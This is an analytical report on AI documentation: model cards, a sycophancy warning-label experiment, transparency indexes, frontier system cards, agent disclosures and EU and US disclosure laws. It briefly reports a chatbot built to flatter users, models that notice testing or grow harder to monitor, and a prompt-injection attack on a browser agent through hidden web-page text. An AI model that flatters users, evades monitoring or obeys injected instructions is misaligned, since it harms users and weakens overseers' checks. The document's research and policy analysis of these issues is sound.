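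An AI nutrition label is mostly a list of facts, so it may have the same weakness. A single rating would be harder to produce for AI than for food, because a model's quality depends on its use. The smile detector might deserve a green rating for sorting holiday photos and a red one for judging job interviews.

### Does a candid warning protect people?

A warning about a specific fault resembles a good limitations section more than a seal does. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such a warning on 2,610 people. Each participant told a chatbot about a real conflict with someone they knew. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that such flattery makes people less willing to repair their relationships.

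One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version stated only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest version added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how the two warnings changed people's answers compared with no label, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks the statistically significant results.

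| Measure | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Belief that it was objective | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they themselves were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Even the largest of these effects is small. If one person saw the warning and another saw no label, the first would have less trust in the chatbot's morals about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

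Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. The evidence for the conclusion about influence is weaker than their title suggests. Before the experiment, they decided to treat a warning as ineffective only if the results ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the 95% intervals include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The estimated effects on this belief, −0.08 and −0.09, are also close to the significant −0.11 for trust in performance. The evidence of failure is clearest for the strongest warning's effect on willingness to repair the conflict, where the results rule out any improvement above 0.09.

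Any protection was still slight, although the warning was specific and stayed on the screen throughout the conversation. Few limitations listed on a model card get that much attention. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. People may also have believed that the chatbot would mislead others but not them.

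The participants also could do little with the information, since they had to use the chatbot they were given. Someone choosing a model for a company can reject it, run more tests or limit what it is used for. The result is therefore a stronger argument against relying on labels to protect the public than against writing candid cards for professionals.

### Can intermediaries read the cards for everyone else?

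Defenders of documentation can reply that the public doesn't need to read it, because auditors, journalists and procurement staff (the people who choose what an organisation buys) can read it on everyone's behalf. If a hospital's buyer rejects a poor diagnostic model because of its card, the hospital's patients benefit without knowing that the card exists. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar division of labour, in which audit documentation is meant for regulators and experts, and a certification label could then show the public that a system has passed.

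Crisan and colleagues' interviews offer some support. Without being asked, 18 of the 20 analysts described how the interactive card would help them share information with colleagues or clients. One said such a card would be a "godsend" for getting a machine learning tool approved at work. Another imagined opening six or seven cards at once to rule out unsuitable models. But these were expectations about a prototype, and nobody observed whether the analysts or their managers made better decisions with it.

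Researchers are intermediaries too, and they have used cards to find problems that most users would miss. But they can do no more with a blank field than other readers can. Jewitt and colleagues could trace licences only where makers had listed their training datasets, and Kadasi and colleagues could check a model against its advertised score only where the card gave one.

Auditors can sometimes find bias without a card by testing the product directly, as Buolamwini did with commercial face recognition. Crisan and colleagues cite research in which public audits reduced bias at the audited companies compared with other companies. A card could save an auditor time by describing tests the maker has already run, but an auditor who relied on it too heavily would miss whatever the maker left out.

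Procurement staff, unlike most readers, can refuse to buy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises organisations not to register a dataset without a datasheet, a policy that gives dataset makers a good reason to supply one. But a datasheet full of boilerplate will pass if nobody checks the answers. The finance director in Crisan and colleagues' study seemed aware of this danger, and said that relying on a model card alone would be "a very quick way to lose your job". A buyer with that attitude would ask the maker for more evidence, and a large customer is much more likely to get it than a visitor to Hugging Face.

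## How much do the leading AI companies disclose?

Documentation for the leading AI models is far longer than the model cards usually found on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is 319 pages long, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be one or two pages. On 11 June Anthropic added a list of corrections, some of them to charts that had named the wrong model.

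### How the card grew

Mitchell and colleagues' sample cards each described a model that did one job. A reader can learn a lot about a smile detector from four error rates broken down by age and gender. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and each of these uses needs its own tests.

Companies also test whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help a person with little expertise carry out the main steps of a biological attack. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for abilities like this and requires stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one.

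A system card also covers the safeguards around a model, which can differ between products and which a card for the model alone would leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

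OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September 2026, is a good example of what these documents now contain. In a section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), OpenAI explains how its tests relate to the model's training and warns that the results are less reliable because a model may notice it is being tested. OpenAI also reports that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", the previous model, so it is harder to catch Astra misbehaving by watching what it writes and does. This is a specific and unfavourable disclosure about a safeguard OpenAI relies on, since it monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers.

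According to the card, OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol.

Yet these long cards often omit basic facts that the 2018 template asked for. According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of the largest companies reverse the pattern found on Hugging Face, where model makers were much more likely to describe training than limitations.

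### Scoring companies on 100 questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of how much AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. The Index scores each company's most important model on 100 yes/no indicators, worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its use after release.

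Companies earn most points for disclosure rather than good behaviour. A company that reports high carbon emissions gets the same point as one that reports low emissions.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into responding.

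| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The December 2025 edition is the latest on the website of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs the Index.

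The average score rose in 2024 largely because the method changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), companies wrote reports addressing each indicator, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This added about 14 points to the average score. The reports were published, so the gain was real, but it depended on researchers asking and companies agreeing to answer.

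According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies willing to write a report fell from 74% in the previous round to 30%. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined.

### Did companies really become more secretive in 2025?

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but about two-thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The five entries that dropped out had averaged about 63, while the four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

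The 6-point average drop may partly reflect a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled them from public sources. This tends to lower a score, because only a company can reveal information that isn't public yet. Anthropic and Mistral lost 42 points between them, while the other seven companies lost an average of 2 points each. That average combines gains at IBM (31 points) and Writer (16) with losses at the other five, including 29 points at Meta and 14 at OpenAI.

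The indicators also changed, with only nine staying the same, 36 adapted from old ones and 55 new. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier to meet. For example, companies now had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. Wan and colleagues did not publish scores for the 2025 models on the old indicators, so the net effect of these changes is unknown.

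The drop from 58 to 41 is therefore poor evidence that companies in general are disclosing less. However, seven of the nine companies did score lower, and in some cases companies clearly disclosed less than before. The table gives five of Wan and colleagues' examples.

| Company | Topic | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Nothing |
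| OpenAI | Who supplied the computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Hardware used for training | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip, but not how many |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Version numbers, and notice to customers of changes | No protocol, only a "lifecycle stage" for each model |
| Mistral | Model weights | Open | Closed |

Mistral's case is different because the company chose a closed model as its flagship instead of withholding a fact about an open one. The other cases are harder to excuse. OpenAI's choice of Microsoft as its supplier was already well known, and nine of the 13 companies named theirs.

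OpenAI also became less specific about how it handles misuse. Its GPT-4 card described how reviewers and software looked for people breaking its rules, and said the company could warn, suspend or ban them. The card for o3, OpenAI's flagship in the 2025 Index, said little about enforcement except that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may violate OpenAI's policies.

Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a decline, and did not count how many disclosures companies withdrew or added overall. Some companies did reveal new facts, such as IBM, which estimated that it spent $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million on processing data and $2 million on the final round of initial training.

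### More about risks than about training

The next table shows the percentage of indicators that six companies satisfied on selected topics in 2025.

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Computing power | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 100 |
| Basic facts about the model | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 100 |
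| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and safeguards, but almost nothing about how they had built their models. Meta's pattern of disclosure was closer to that of a typical Hugging Face card. xAI scored zero on four of the five topics, including risks and safeguards.

Companies gave several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's entries describe the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with facts about a model's design and data, could help competitors copy its approach or attackers find weaknesses. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

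IBM satisfied every indicator about data and computing power, so companies can disclose this information. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand this information before they buy, and its model, which cost $10 million, probably involves fewer valuable secrets than the models of companies competing to build the most capable one. Wan and colleagues also disclose that Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say that this did not affect the scores.

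Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. If a model saw the questions during training, a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

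### Why xAI can score both 14 and about 80

The AI Transparency Atlas rates some of the same companies much more favorably. Mamirov and colleagues used software to search public sources for information about 50 models. They then had three language models rate the level of detail on each topic and took the majority rating. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while smaller providers mostly scored between 40% and 65%. The paper does not break down individual models' scores by category.

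The 50 models, including those from the leading companies, lost the most points as a group for information about deceptive behaviour. Each could earn up to four points in this area, and together they lost 148 of the possible 200, so the average model earned only about a quarter of the points. They also lost 124 of the 200 points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of the 200 for child safety.

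xAI tied for last place in the Transparency Index, so its high score here needs explaining. One reason may be timing. The Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025 with a model card that covers refusals, attacks on the model and dangerous uses.

The two scoring systems also weight topics differently. The Atlas gives 45% of its points to safety tests and critical risks and 15% to data. The Index gives 34 of its 100 points to data and other inputs and 10 to risks and safeguards in the model. A company that writes a lot about safety but keeps its training secret will therefore score much better in the Atlas than in the Index.

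The Atlas's method is also less reliable. Mamirov and colleagues do not report checking the language models' judgements against people's. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for a similar search, it found useful information that the researchers had missed, but an expert had to sort through other material that only looked relevant. However, the Atlas cost less than $3 to run, while the Index took a team about a year.

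### Models released before their cards

Even a thorough model card cannot help people who choose a model before the card is published. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a safety report. Critics accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

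OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning it was not among the most advanced. Yet it did better at programming than some of the models then available. A voluntary promise can depend heavily on its wording, because the company that makes it also decides which models it covers.

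xAI gave no explanation at all. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and on 17 July Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published any safety testing for this or earlier versions. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed or would follow.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. gentic.news (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March without a system card, although it may have been the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks. The article is an AI-generated summary of a single post on the forum LessWrong, so it needs confirmation from a better source. Before launching GPT-6 Astra later in the year, OpenAI promised to publish the system card with the model.

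A delay of a few weeks matters more for these models than for most because companies replace them every few months and many customers switch soon after a launch. Outsiders also lose the chance to question the tests before people start relying on the model.

### AI agents have less documentation than the models inside them

Much of the leading companies' work now goes into AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for public information on 45 topics for each agent, for a total of 1,350 entries.

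The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%) on safety, evaluation and social impact. The figures imply that only about 8% of entries on all other topics were empty. Agent developers, like those who publish on Hugging Face, therefore leave safety sections blank far more often than other sections.

| What developers disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
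| Results of their own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

Staufer and colleagues report that developers disclose more about their agents' capabilities than about their safety. The gap is fairly small for test results. Developers published capability results for nine agents and safety results for five, and most developers published neither. Customers of business software can often try an agent before they buy it, so its developer may see little need to publish benchmark scores.

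The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also build the underlying models. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety topics. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on just one.

Most other developers build on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. They could point customers to that model's card, but it cannot cover what they add. ChatGPT Agent asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying for an order, whereas Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries out a task without asking. In 2025 security researchers found that attackers could give Comet instructions through text hidden on a malicious web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results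 for Comet.

Developers of business agents mostly treated safety as a matter of data security. HubSpot, for example, holds several security certificates and had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but it published neither the method nor the results. A buyer can take some reassurance from the certificates that HubSpot protects customer records, but can't learn from them how often an agent changes the wrong record.

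Staufer and colleagues used only public information, so a blank entry doesn't mean the developer ran no tests. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but developers of only four of the 30 agents replied with substantive comments.

### Companies choose their own tests

On a favourable reading, the leading companies now publish far more about risk than almost anyone on Hugging Face, where most cards had no limitations section in 2022. Some of what they publish is candid. OpenAI told customers that its new model was harder to monitor, though it did not have to, and Anthropic publicly lists the mistakes in its own card. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Anthropic's transparency "industry-leading" and praises its tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research without human help. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on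 the dangers of AI.

The less favourable reading is that each company decides what to test, which results to publish and when. The institute's 2025 comparison found that Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not for chemical ones. Anthropic may have had good reason to put biology first, because a disease can spread from person to person. But someone who read only about the biological tests could easily assume that the company had tested for both.

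Companies also have some freedom to decide what counts as a bad result. According to the 2026 index, their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, fully independent audits or a clear rule about who makes the final decision. Without a number fixed in advance, a company can see a worrying result and then decide that it falls within the limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies have weakened key commitments. In the index, which grades safety practices in general as well as disclosure, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

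A system card can accurately describe every test it includes and still mislead readers if the company left out the tests that went badly. If companies published a list of planned tests before running them, outsiders could spot missing results more easily. Independent testers can also help, but in 2025 only five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks.

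Companies disclose little about what happens once millions of people use a model, which no test before release can show. In the 2025 Transparency Index, they satisfied only 25% of the indicators on how people use their models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which examined 13 organisations, found that companies had made uneven progress in publishing such information and were increasingly sharing information in private. Private reports may help the officials who receive them, but customers and independent researchers cannot check them.

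## Do legal requirements produce better documentation?

Since 2025, some AI developers have been legally required to document their AI. The threat of a fine may lead a company to publish an awkward fact that it would leave out of a voluntary card. But a company can answer every question on a compulsory form and still disclose very little.

| Requirement | Who must comply | Who sees the answers | Penalty |
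|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The public | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU technical documentation | The same providers, with an exception for many open-source models | Regulators on request; developers who build on the model get a shorter version | The same |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | The public | None in the law itself; probably unfair competition law |
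| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that take the most computing power to train | The public, but some reports go only to state officials | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| US health software rule, until 28 December 2026 | Makers of certified health records software that includes predictive tools | Hospitals and others who use the software | Loss of certification |

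### The EU's training summaries arrived with the fines

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces it, could not impose fines until a year later. The Commission can now also inspect models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began.

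The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format in a six-page template with three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the rough size of the training data. The second lists the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, pages collected from the web, users' data, synthetic data and any other sources. The third covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

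Some of these fields require little detail. Providers give the size of their data in bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises these broad bands, since the group had proposed a template with precise figures. Other fields require more. A company that collects web pages must name its crawlers (the programs that fetch the pages) and list the top 10% of websites by the amount of content it took. Small companies can give a shorter list.

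For the first year, the largest companies mostly ignored the template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a search in January 2026 that found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout. In March, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the researchers work, has continued to count published summaries.

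| Date | Summaries found | Models that appeared to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5, including Microsoft's document | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from its *GPAI Training Transparency*. By December, all six of the large companies had published at least one summary. The timing strongly suggests that the prospect of a fine persuaded them to publish, because the legal duty was already in force while they published nothing.

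Coverage is still incomplete. The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of expected summaries that the lab had found fell from 66% to 63%. Both percentages are rough, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Microsoft has also published summaries for old models, such as Phi-1, that are not due until 2027.

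Some of the summaries counted as missing may exist. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* that there is no central register, so each provider chooses where to publish. The lab found OpenAI's summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

### What the summaries leave out

Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary using 242 small checks, such as whether it names the provider and whether it gives contact details. A summary earns 1 point for a sufficient answer, half a point for a partial one and 0 for a missing or useless one. Important questions carry more weight. Each summary gets a transparency grade for how clear, complete, consistent and correct the answers are, and a usefulness grade for how easily people can find and understand them.

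The table shows the lab's December grades for selected providers.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
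| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

None of the 26 graded summaries from the six largest companies scored above C+ on either measure. Of all 64 summaries the lab had graded, only 15 earned a B or better for transparency, and nearly all came from smaller developers.

The lab's August review found that most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive changes with every update, so a newspaper cannot tell from such an answer whether its articles were in the training data. The lab found no provider that listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Mistral and some other providers did not name their crawlers, and a website's owner needs those names to block them.

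Other answers were too vague to check. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular method to filter out illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it did. In its earlier document, for a model called Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

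A company that collects web pages knows what its crawler is called and can look up which sites it visited, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the blanks here, though it may explain many on Hugging Face.

In their grading, Blankvoort and colleagues treat optional fields as compulsory, so a summary that complies with the law can still lose points. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is weaker than having two people score it independently. The usefulness grade also mixes content with presentation, and Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM3 model lost points partly because the page was hard to export.

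The form is also easier for some developers to fill in. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, so most of the difficult questions about web crawling did not apply. A high grade does not guarantee that the answers are true, because outsiders usually cannot compare a summary with the training data.

IBM is the oddest case because it satisfied every indicator about data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet the lab could not find an EU summary for any of four recent IBM models. IBM may have published the same facts in another format, or published summaries that the lab missed. Counting completed forms can therefore understate how much a company discloses, or overstate it when the answers are vague.

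### California's law on training data

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI they offer to people in the state, whether free or paid. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the law seems to apply well beyond the large AI companies and may cover a business that materially modifies someone else's model. It exempts only security tools, aircraft operation and national defence.

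The law lists 12 items, including where the data came from, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it and whether any of it is synthetic. But the law does not define how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, as the business news site PYMNTS notes. The law also sets no penalty. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a legislative committee wrote in its analysis that it expected the state to enforce the requirements through California's unfair competition law.

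PYMNTS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic structured their first filings to address all 12 items, which would give them a perfect fill rate, though their candour is more doubtful. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* calls Anthropic's filing "maximally vague" because it mentions web scraping without saying how much and mostly repeats what was already known about the industry. The blogger also doubts that Anthropic learned anything about its own data from writing it. If the blogger is right, writing the filing did not prompt the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from datasheets.

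This is one critic's opinion of one filing, and nobody appears to have graded the California filings as systematically as the EU summaries. But it is consistent with the EU grades, where every graded Anthropic summary received a D+ for usefulness.

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), xAI argues that the law forces companies to disclose proprietary training datasets. AI CERTs' *California’s Data Transparency Law* reports that a federal judge refused to block enforcement. AI CERTs sells professional certificates and is a weak source for a court ruling, and a refusal of this kind normally leaves the constitutional questions open.

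The dispute over trade secrets also gives other companies a reason to write in general terms. PYMNTS notes that the state has issued no guidance on the line between adequate disclosure and exposing a trade secret. A company worried about both lawsuits and competitors will probably address each item in as little detail as it can.

### California's law on frontier models

SB 53, which took effect on the same day, deals with risks rather than data. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can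 serve as the report.

The law closes two gaps left by voluntary documentation. It defines a frontier model by computing power, so a company can no longer decide which models count, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. It also makes the publication deadline legally binding. A large developer that publishes its risk results weeks after a launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, now risks a penalty if the law covers the model.

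SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, a developer may redact parts of its report to protect trade secrets or security if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The report also does not have to cover training data or model size, the facts that the leading companies most often withhold.

It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has changed, because most large developers were already publishing system cards. No study appears to have compared their reports from before and after the law. GPT-5.4 Pro would be a good case to examine, because OpenAI reportedly released it without a system card in March 2026. The missing card would not prove a violation, since OpenAI could have published the required facts in another document, or the model might not count as new under the law.

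### US health software: a label required and then dropped

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software that American hospitals use to keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so software makers have good reason to seek certification.

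From January 2025, makers of certified software had to provide 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they included, such as an alert for sepsis. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, its known risks, how well it performed, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. The software could mark some attributes, such as results on data from other hospitals, as not available, so readers could at least tell that the information was known to be missing and that the field had not been overlooked.

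ONC proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still completely removed what it calls AI "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The requirement, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks, ends on 28 December 2026.

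According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for other federal rules. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the card requirement. Some argued that the cards were meant for the hospital staff who choose and oversee software.

The commenters have a good point, because a doctor can do little with a description of a tool's training data, but a committee can use it to reject the tool before the hospital buys it. How often doctors open the cards is therefore a poor measure of the cards' value. The cost argument is hard to assess because ONC's headline saving of $1.55 billion is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity, and it covers all the changes in the rule, not just the cards.

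A study of how developers filled in the 31 attributes, and whether any hospital changed its mind because of them, would have been better evidence, but none appears to exist. Developers had to show the attributes to their software's users but not to the public, so outside researchers could not simply collect and grade them as the Dublin lab did with the EU summaries. After almost two years of compulsory labels, nobody can say how many were blank, vague or wrong.

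Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably no AI committee to read it.

### Documents that only regulators see

The AI Act also requires technical documentation that providers do not have to publish. The EU's Code of Practice, released in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for it. Signing the Code is voluntary (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*), but a provider that does not sign must meet the same legal duties another way. xAI, for instance, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

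The form covers the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. It marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or developers who build on the model. The required answer can vary by reader. For example, the AI Office can ask for the number of parameters to two significant figures, while these developers get only a range.

Confidentiality could make these answers more candid, since providers can share trade secrets with a regulator without revealing them to competitors, but it also prevents anyone but the regulator from checking the answers. Developers who build on a model can at least complain if its documentation is poor. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a channel for them, along with a whistleblower tool.

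A regulator can hold records of problems with an AI program without making them public, as happened in a Medicare pilot. In six states, Medicare uses AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records showing that in the first three months the agency sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, over problems such as late decisions and denials that seemed wrong. The agency did not announce the demands, which became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

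The records also included results from after launch, which no vendor could have put on a card beforehand. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

Similar facts about frontier models may be harder to obtain. SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services but exempts those reports from public records requests.

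### Too early to judge, or already a pattern?

Defenders of these laws can argue that the first filings are a poor guide to later ones. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and it appears not to have fined anybody over a summary yet. The first companies to use the EU template had no accepted examples to follow, and Blankvoort and colleagues themselves struggled to define an ideal answer to some questions. The Swiss AI Initiative met the researchers to discuss its summary and planned to take their criticisms into account in the next one. Microsoft received a D and an F for its Phi-4 document, but all its graded summaries for newer models earned a C+ for transparency.

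Other companies seem to have learned less. OpenAI received the same grades for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after enforcement began, as for the much older GPT-5.2. A lack of examples cannot fully explain this, because the Swiss summary, one of the best so far, was public by January 2026. A lack of resources cannot fully explain it either, because several of the highest grades went to organisations with far less money than OpenAI.

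The early filings in California and Europe have the same weakness, although the two laws differ in form and penalties. Companies mostly address the required topics but avoid details that somebody could check or use, as one would expect if they were trying to satisfy the law at the lowest cost. A regulator can easily prove that a document is missing, but to punish a vague one it must argue about what "sufficiently detailed" or "high-level" means. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies a similar gap between the disclosures that laws require and the enforcement needed to make companies comply.

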